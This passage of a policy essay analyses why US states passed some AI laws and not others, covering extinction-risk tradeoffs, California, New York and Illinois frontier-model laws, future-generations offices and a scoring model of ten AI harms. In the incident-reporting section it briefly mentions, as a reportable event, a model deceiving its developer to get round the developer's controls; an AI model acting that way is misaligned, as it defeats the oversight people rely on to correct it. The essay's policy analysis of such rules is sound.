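The missing votes matter more when the question is whether to build a dangerous technology at all. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth from AI. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, which is a standard assumption, the answer is as much as 33 percent. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the acceptable risk falls to 2 percent or lower. But it rises again to about 25 percent if AI also halves death rates, for example by curing cancer and heart disease.

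Someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to mind whether she dies of cancer or in an AI disaster that causes human extinction. The difference is enormous for people not yet born, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. Well-informed but selfish voters could therefore take a gamble on AI that future people would vote against. Real voters care about their children and grandchildren, which brings their interests closer to those of future people, but politicians cannot consult later generations.

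Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the long-term future, think calculations that count only living people miss most of what is at stake. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion people born each century, there would be 100 trillion future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then save 100 billion of them in expectation, compared with eight million people alive today.

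Shulman and Thornley object that this argument demands more than a democratic government could do. On the same figures, cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would save a million expected lives. A government that counted those lives in full would have to make almost any such cut, even if it had to raise taxes steeply and slash pensions and medical care to pay for it, and voters would soon remove it. Many people also reject the premise because they do not think it wrongs anybody if future people never exist.

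One reply is that valuing people equally does not oblige a government to demand unlimited sacrifice. Most people think foreigners' lives matter as much as their neighbours', but still think there are limits to what a state may take from its citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist can accept the same limits. Extinction may also be especially bad for reasons that do not depend on adding up future lives, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations built. Shulman and Thornley answer that an official cannot use such arguments to work out how much risk a billion dollars has to remove to be worth spending, but can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They believe that governments that followed it would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy would. They leave it to longtermists to persuade voters to pay for extras that mainly help later generations,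 such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

Discounting determines how much weight such analysis gives to later generations. Saving a life valued at $12 million 200 years from now counts as about $16 today at a discount rate of 7 percent a year, and about $229,000 at 2 percent. Agencies discount partly because money invested now will grow, which is a good reason to discount future costs, and partly because people prefer to have benefits sooner. The second reason is hard to apply to other people's lives, because our preference for earlier benefits does not make a death in 2226 matter less to the person who dies. The choice of rate matters much less for a disaster in the next ten years. Even at 7 percent the benefit only halves, and about 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive.

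### From a veto to three state laws

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law to prevent AI catastrophes. If voters seldom reward prevention, such laws should be rare, especially before any catastrophe has happened. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and let the attorney general sue those who did not. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

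The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. His objection is reasonable, but it is an argument for covering more models, and the law he signed a year later also covers the largest ones. He also asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended openness, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and argued that policy should address harms that had not yet occurred.

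Scott Wiener turned much of that advice into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

| Bill or law | Main duties on the largest developers | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms; be able to shut a model down; publish a safety plan; report incidents | Yearly, from 2026 |
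| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| New York RAISE Act, applies from 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan; report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026 | Much the same as in California and New York | From 2028 |

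Engine also lists a 2026 Connecticut act that contains rules for frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute leaves Connecticut out of its count of three states.

No disaster or famous victim prompted these laws, so they needed politicians willing to take up the subject, as Wilson's theory of entrepreneurial politics would suggest. These politicians included Scott Wiener and the sponsors of the New York bill, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. They could point to warnings from the field's best-known scientists, which helped make up for the lack of an example.

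The laws also cost companies little to comply with. Most leading developers had published their own safety plans before any state required one, and 16 companies had promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. SB 53 mainly turned that promise into a legal duty. It dropped the general duty of care in SB 1047, much as Colorado's legislature later dropped companies' duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The low cost reduced opposition, and some companies became supporters. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill. According to Engine, the company called this "reverse federalism", meaning that rules in a few big states become the national norm.

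OpenAI may have changed its position because it came to think the rules useful, or because it preferred three similar state laws to a stricter one. Its support for outside audits suggests it was not only trying to avoid burdens, but the audits do not start until 2028. In either case, the companies' agreement probably mattered more than public worry about AI, which was widespread but did not stop Newsom from vetoing SB 1047.

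Governments that do not answer to American voters have adopted similar measures. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to manage "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following a July 2025 code of practice, which asks them to plan for at least one level of capability that no current model has reached. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's binding rules require safety assessments before public release, but Zhang and colleagues judge that they mainly address harmful content and security, with little on catastrophes. Officials in all these places read the same scientists, so expert concern is more likely than voter pressure to be the common cause.

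### What the laws leave out

Under California's law, each developer writes its own plan and sets the danger level at which it will act. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its plan or failing to publish one, but officials do not have to approve the plan and cannot stop a release because the plan is too weak. The Illinois audits will involve an outside party in the process for the first time.

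The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four events that count in California, and New York has adopted the same list. Theft of a frontier model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. If a criminal gang copied a model and had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty under this rule to report it. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if nobody has been hurt.

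Near misses are the best available substitute for experience of a catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields collect them systematically and that AI has no comparable, widely used system. The final text of the RAISE Act improves on an early version, which tied its safety incidents to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the California and New York rules cover only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure of the reports. Companies may report more frankly in confidence, and publishing an account of a security failure could help attackers. But confidentiality also prevents voters from learning about near misses, so the politicians who insisted on reporting get no credit for it.

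Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to go through a federal testing programme before release. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Engine says would put parts of the Trump administration's AI agenda into law.

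In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress. The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It went further than California's law in one respect, because that law gives officials no power to block a model. But a government is unlikely to have proof of an imminent catastrophe in advance, for the reasons Jonathan Wiener gives.

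### Offices for people not yet born

Some countries have created official proxies for future people. They differ in their powers and in how long they have lasted.

| Body | Powers | Effect on decisions | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Demand information from public bodies; ask parliament for time to comment on bills | Comments on many bills, though its own influence is hard to isolate | Parliament named no successor when the commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the office |
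| Hungary's parliamentary commissioner, 2008 | Investigate complaints; call for a halt to harmful projects; take part in court cases | Opposed a straw-burning power plant near the Tokaj wine region, which was never built | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012, with weaker powers |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Seventeen members of parliament answer the government's regular report on the future; they seldom handle bills | Mostly on what parliament discusses | Permanent since 2000 |
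| Wales's commissioner, under an act of 2015 | Advise and review public bodies, which must respond publicly to recommendations | Opposed a motorway near Newport, which the first minister rejected in 2019 | Now has its second commissioner |

The two bodies that could delay a bill or intervene against a project lasted only a few years in their original form, while the two that mainly advise are still working. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and Hungary's government weakened many independent institutions at the same time. But the pattern makes sense, because politicians who lose time or projects to a commissioner have a strong reason to get rid of the office, and the future people it represents cannot vote against them. Israeli legislators complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work, and few voters defended it.

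The Welsh motorway is the clearest case of a decision that went the commissioner's way, but it is weak evidence of the office's influence. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, overruled a planning inspector who had backed the road. He cited both its cost and its environmental damage, and said he would have rejected it on cost alone. The act is also hard to enforce. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, because its duties were too general to give them a case. Finland's committee has even less direct power, but its members are elected politicians who sit on other committees and sometimes become ministers, so they may spread the habit of looking ahead, though nobody has measured whether they do.

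International bodies have so far taken up the cause of future generations without giving anybody power over decisions. In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, which took note of a proposal for a special envoy and scheduled a review of progress for 2028. Since December 2024 Glenn Micallef, a European Commissioner, has been responsible for intergenerational fairness, along with youth, culture and sport. He takes part in the Commission's joint decisions but cannot veto a colleague's proposal.

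A court has done more for the long term than any of these offices. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the cutting of emissions until after 2030, which would restrict the freedom of the young people who had complained. The court held that people not yet born had no individual rights to enforce. Parliament tightened the targets within three months. A similar case about catastrophic AI risk would be harder to win, because the German judges could start from an estimate of how much carbon the country had left to emit, and no government has set a comparable limit on the risk of an AI disaster.

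## How well these factors predict AI law

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk, although it has no identifiable victims and wins politicians few votes. Colorado's legislature gutted the best-known law against algorithmic discrimination, which harms people who can vote and sue. An explanation of AI law based on votes, attention, victims and organised interests has to account for both cases. Scoring ten harms by the same rules gives a rough idea of how often that explanation works.

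### The scoring rules

Each harm gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four factors.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting power, including proxies | Most of those harmed cannot vote, and few voters act for them | Only some can vote, or they are few, or most do not know about the harm | Many voters know that it affects them or people they speak for |
| Salience | Little coverage outside the specialist press | National coverage or wide concern, but little sign that it moves votes | Candidates campaign on it |
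| Identifiable victims | Known only from statistics | Known people, but AI's part is hard to trace | Known people and a traceable cause |
| Weak or divided opposition | Strong and mostly united | Strong, but split or facing an equally organised other side | Little organised opposition |

A total of 0 to 2 predicts no law, 3 to 5 predicts duties only on people who misuse AI, and 6 to 8 predicts duties that a regulator or court can enforce against companies. The outcome is the strongest AI rule on that harm that Congress or any state had passed by early December 2026, even if it was not yet in force. Study committees and budget items do not count.

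### Health insurers

Health insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and therefore whether to pay for it. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine care. That November the families of two Wisconsin men who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging it had relied on a faulty program to stop paying for the men's nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

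In September 2024 California passed a law, sponsored by the state's medical association, that requires a doctor or other qualified health professional, not software, to decide when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Maryland law stops insurers from denying, delaying or changing care solely on an AI recommendation, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a review of 276 state AI laws for the Institute for Family Studies. Arizona, Nebraska and Texas also passed laws on insurers' use of AI that year. In the first half of 2026, Brennen counted insurer laws in both Republican states, such as Iowa, and Democratic ones, such as Washington. Alabama's governor signed another in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation*.

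A patient whose insurer refuses to pay gets a letter saying so, while most rejected job applicants get less information they can use. Her doctor also loses income and time to these refusals and belongs to an association with lobbyists.

The laws have two weaknesses. Cigna's doctors were already signing the refusals, so requiring a doctor to decide achieves little unless the doctor must also read the file. Federal law also largely exempts employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through a job.

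### The results

| Harm | Votes | Salience | Victims | Weak opposition | Total | Predicted duties | Actual duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Companies | Companies |
| Chatbots and minors | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Companies | Companies |
| Data center costs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Companies | Companies |
| AI denials by health insurers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Users | Companies |
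| Artists' work and likeness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Users | Companies |
| Catastrophic risk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Users | Companies |
| Data workers and civilians abroad | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Users | None |
| Algorithmic discrimination | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | None | Companies, since weakened |
| Lost entry-level jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None | None |
| AI in immigration enforcement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | None | None |

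The scores predict only five of the ten outcomes correctly, whereas guessing "companies" for every harm would have got seven right. A harm reaches the top of the scale, duties on companies, if just one of the fifty states imposes them. All four predictions of duties on users were wrong, because no harm ended up in that middle category.

The totals are much better at ranking the harms. Seven harms led to a law and three did not, so there are 21 ways to pair a harm from one group with a harm from the other. The harm that led to a law has the higher total in 17 of these pairs, the totals are equal in three, and the harm without a law has the higher total in one.

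Voting power alone does about as well, with 18 pairs right and none wrong. So does weak opposition, but that result is the least trustworthy here because opponents tend to look weak once they have lost. Identifiable victims alone get nine pairs right and five wrong, which fits the failure of the larger experiments on sympathy for named victims. Eight of the ten harms score 1 on salience, so the table provides little evidence about that factor.

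### Frontier models and discrimination

Catastrophic risk and algorithmic discrimination both reach the top of the outcome scale, but they have fared differently. The number of states with frontier model laws rose from zero to three in about a year. Over much the same period, Colorado dropped companies' duty to prevent discrimination, and broad bills elsewhere failed. Discrimination remains at the top of the scale because Colorado's weaker act still binds companies and Illinois has passed a narrower law. According to Hayden, the Illinois law forbids employers that use predictive software from discriminating by race, including by using an applicant's zip code as a stand-in for race.

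The scores explain some of the contrast, since AI companies split over frontier rules while business was mostly united against Colorado's 2024 act. The number of companies affected probably mattered too. California's frontier law applies to a handful of developers, most of which already published safety plans. Colorado's original act would have applied to employers, lenders and landlords in every legislator's district, and would have required checks that few of them already did.

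The contrast is also smaller than it looks. A duty of reasonable care failed on both subjects, and most of the surviving requirements are paperwork, though frontier developers must also follow the plans they publish.

### Organised supporters

The laws on insurers' denials, artists' likenesses and catastrophic risk are all stronger than the scores predict, and all three had organised supporters. Doctors' associations backed the insurance laws, record companies and the actors' union backed the likeness laws, and leading scientists and at least one AI company backed the catastrophic risk laws. The scoring rules count opponents in detail but give supporters credit only when they match the opposition.

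Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that the head of a trade group for bail insurers was central to drafting Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk scores. The group's members lose business when courts use software to release defendants who would otherwise have paid for bail. The researchers conclude that industries threatened by AI can push Republican legislators towards regulation, and are often better at lobbying than the newer AI firms. Workers who lose jobs to AI rarely have an industry on their side, because their employers save money by replacing them.

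The scoring errs in the other direction on harm to people abroad, where it wrongly predicts a law. This harm gets 2 points for identifiable victims because of the schoolchildren killed in Minab. When points are added up, sympathy for victims can make up for their lack of political voice. Under the formula for political weight, that can happen only if voters outside the harmed group would switch their votes. A rule that predicts no law when victims have no voting power would get this case right.

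Adding a column for supporters or changing how the points combine would improve the fit, but it would also tailor the theory to ten results that are already known.

### Severity, existing law and free speech

If legislators acted first on the worst harms, catastrophic risk should have got the strictest rules, but it got some of the lightest. Severity still can't be ruled out as an explanation, because there is no common measure of it, and a child's death is clearly worse than a lost job interview.

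Legislators do not seem to work from researchers' lists of risks either. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The reports discussed benefits more than risks, covered the risks briefly, and only partly matched a standard catalogue of risks drawn from research.

A better objection is that some harms need no new law. Discrimination is already illegal in every state, and Hayden thinks algorithmic discrimination laws at best repeat this. That gave Colorado's legislators a respectable reason to retreat. But the objection does not explain why states passed AI laws on health insurers, which they already regulated, and on sexual images of children, which they had already banned. It also cannot explain inaction on lost entry-level jobs, because employers are generally free to stop hiring.

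Free speech limits explain one difference among deepfake laws. Judges have blocked election deepfake laws that threatened satire, while laws against sexual images made without consent are easier to define and defend. But free speech limits don't explain why chatbots got laws and hiring tools didn't, because a chatbot's replies look more like speech than a hiring score does. They may still affect chatbot laws, since the judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit said only that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

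### Ease of drafting

Legislators have moved from broad bills to bills on single harms, which are simpler to write. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) also reported this shift.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, sorted 386 bills from the Brookings Institution's tracker into three themes. Of the 114 bills on how government itself should manage AI, 44 (38.6 percent) had passed. The passage rate was 15.5 percent for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills that protect individuals. They suspect that legislators have trouble agreeing on what counts as fair, for example between insurers and the people they insure.

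There are two reasons to be cautious about these rates. The same team had earlier reported that none of the bills on sexual deepfakes or child abuse images in its data had become law, even though MultiState counted dozens of deepfake laws that year. And besides being simple, bills on government's own use of AI have the advantage of costing private companies nothing.

Narrow bills aren't guaranteed to pass either. MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* describes targeted bills that stalled in 2025. Electricity tariffs for data centers are highly technical, and they passed.

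### Party politics

The two parties pass AI laws at similar rates. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that governors had signed 219 state AI bills by August 2025, 136 of them (62 percent) in states that Donald Trump won. Trump also won 62 percent of the fifty states. According to Brennen, by July 2026, 61 percent of states under full Republican control and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control had passed an AI law that year.

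The parties differ more over what the laws should do. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About two thirds wanted to start regulating AI now, with no real gap between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favoured formal government regulation. On AI in policing, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they invited took part, so the exact percentages mean little.

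Their histories of five early laws reveal more. Idaho's bill at first required proof that risk scores were free of bias. When opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to fix, the Republican sponsor settled for requiring open inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.

In 2019 Illinois passed a law, with support from both parties, that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against a bill to have employers report applicants' race if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person, even though it carried no penalties. In Colorado, a 2021 bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. The next year, some of the bill's opponents supported limits on face recognition in schools and policing, after six academics had given evidence for them.

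Legislators thus seem to divide by party when a harm is called racial bias, but not when it is called secrecy. This is plausibly another reason broad discrimination rules did badly. But all five bills became law, so these cases cannot show that the label stops bills from passing.

Party also has a limited effect on final votes. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 final votes on AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support bills that protect consumers, but their estimated chance of voting yes was still 84 percent. Bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so much of the selection happens earlier. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues) covers 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026. Referral to a specialist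 committee was the main hurdle before a floor vote, and after that, support from both parties decided whether a bill became law.

That finding is not clear evidence against the four factors, because a sympathetic victim or a large bloc of voters is one reason both parties support a bill. Party also cannot explain why discrimination rules lost ground in Colorado, where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers.

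### Copying between states

States copy one another, though studies disagree about how much. Parinandi and colleagues found that a state was no likelier to pass an AI law if a neighbour had done so. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the University of California, Davis, summarises preliminary results from a team there that show the opposite.

The second team's data run to 2025 and include 175 laws, compared with 27 in the earlier study. The team also excluded nearly 400 of about 1,500 bills in the national legislatures' database because they had nothing to do with AI. But neighbouring states often have similar voters and industries, so they might pass similar laws without copying each other.

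Comparing the wording of bills is a more direct test. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) checked 1,804 state and federal bills against three model bills: one from a civil rights group, one from a conservative legislators' network, and one reportedly from Workday, the company that Derek Mobley is suing over its hiring software. They counted a bill as a close match if it repeated at least ten sentences of a model bill nearly word for word, and found only about 25 matches. Bills resembling Workday's fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025, possibly because the press had exposed the model bill. The method misses paraphrase and would not catch bills that borrow from another state's law, as several chatbot bills did from Oregon's.

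Copying can explain how fast chatbot laws spread once California and New York had acted, but not why those states acted or why other states enacted chatbot laws rather than versions of Colorado's 2024 act.

### A fairer test

Ten cases are very few, and the harms were scored after the outcomes had occurred. Several harms are also borderline between categories. If each harm's score could shift by one point, the number of correct predictions could be anywhere from one to eight.

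The choice of harms is open to the same objection, because such lists leave out harms that nobody has noticed. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI may erode people's skills and become addictive. Among roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, they found ten on threats to thinking and mental health, and none on the loss of skills.

The outcomes also come from the United States. The European Union's AI Act covers both asylum and hiring software, so the prediction of no law on AI in immigration would be wrong there.

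A fair test would make its predictions before anyone knew the results. Researchers could take every state AI bill introduced by, say, 1 March 2027 and have two people score each one independently, using evidence fixed in advance. They might measure salience by the number of national news stories in the previous year, and opposition by the number of lobbyists registered against similar bills in earlier sessions. They would then publish the probability that each bill would pass and compare it with the outcome once the sessions ended.

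Counting correct predictions would not be enough. About 12 percent of state AI bills became law in 2025, so a forecaster who said that every bill would fail would be right 88 percent of the time. A better measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. Giving every bill a 12 percent chance produces a score of:

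0.12 × (1 − 0.12)² + 0.88 × (0 − 0.12)² ≈ 0.106

Lower scores are better, so forecasts from the four factors would have to score clearly below 0.106. They should also beat forecasts that use only party control, the sponsors and the committee. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) offers a tougher benchmark, a method that uses the wording of bills and facts about their sponsors to predict which ones reach the floor.

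Congress would need a separate baseline, because far fewer of its bills pass. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) has AI systems forecast the outcomes of 99 bills and gives them a historical rate of 14 enacted out of 558, or 2.5 percent. AI systems could also do the scoring cheaply, provided their training data ended before the votes. Otherwise, they might have learned the outcomes in training.

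Even this test would cover only harms that had reached a bill. To study the others, researchers could take a fixed list of harms from a published catalogue of risks, score them all on the same day, and check each year which ones any legislator had taken up.
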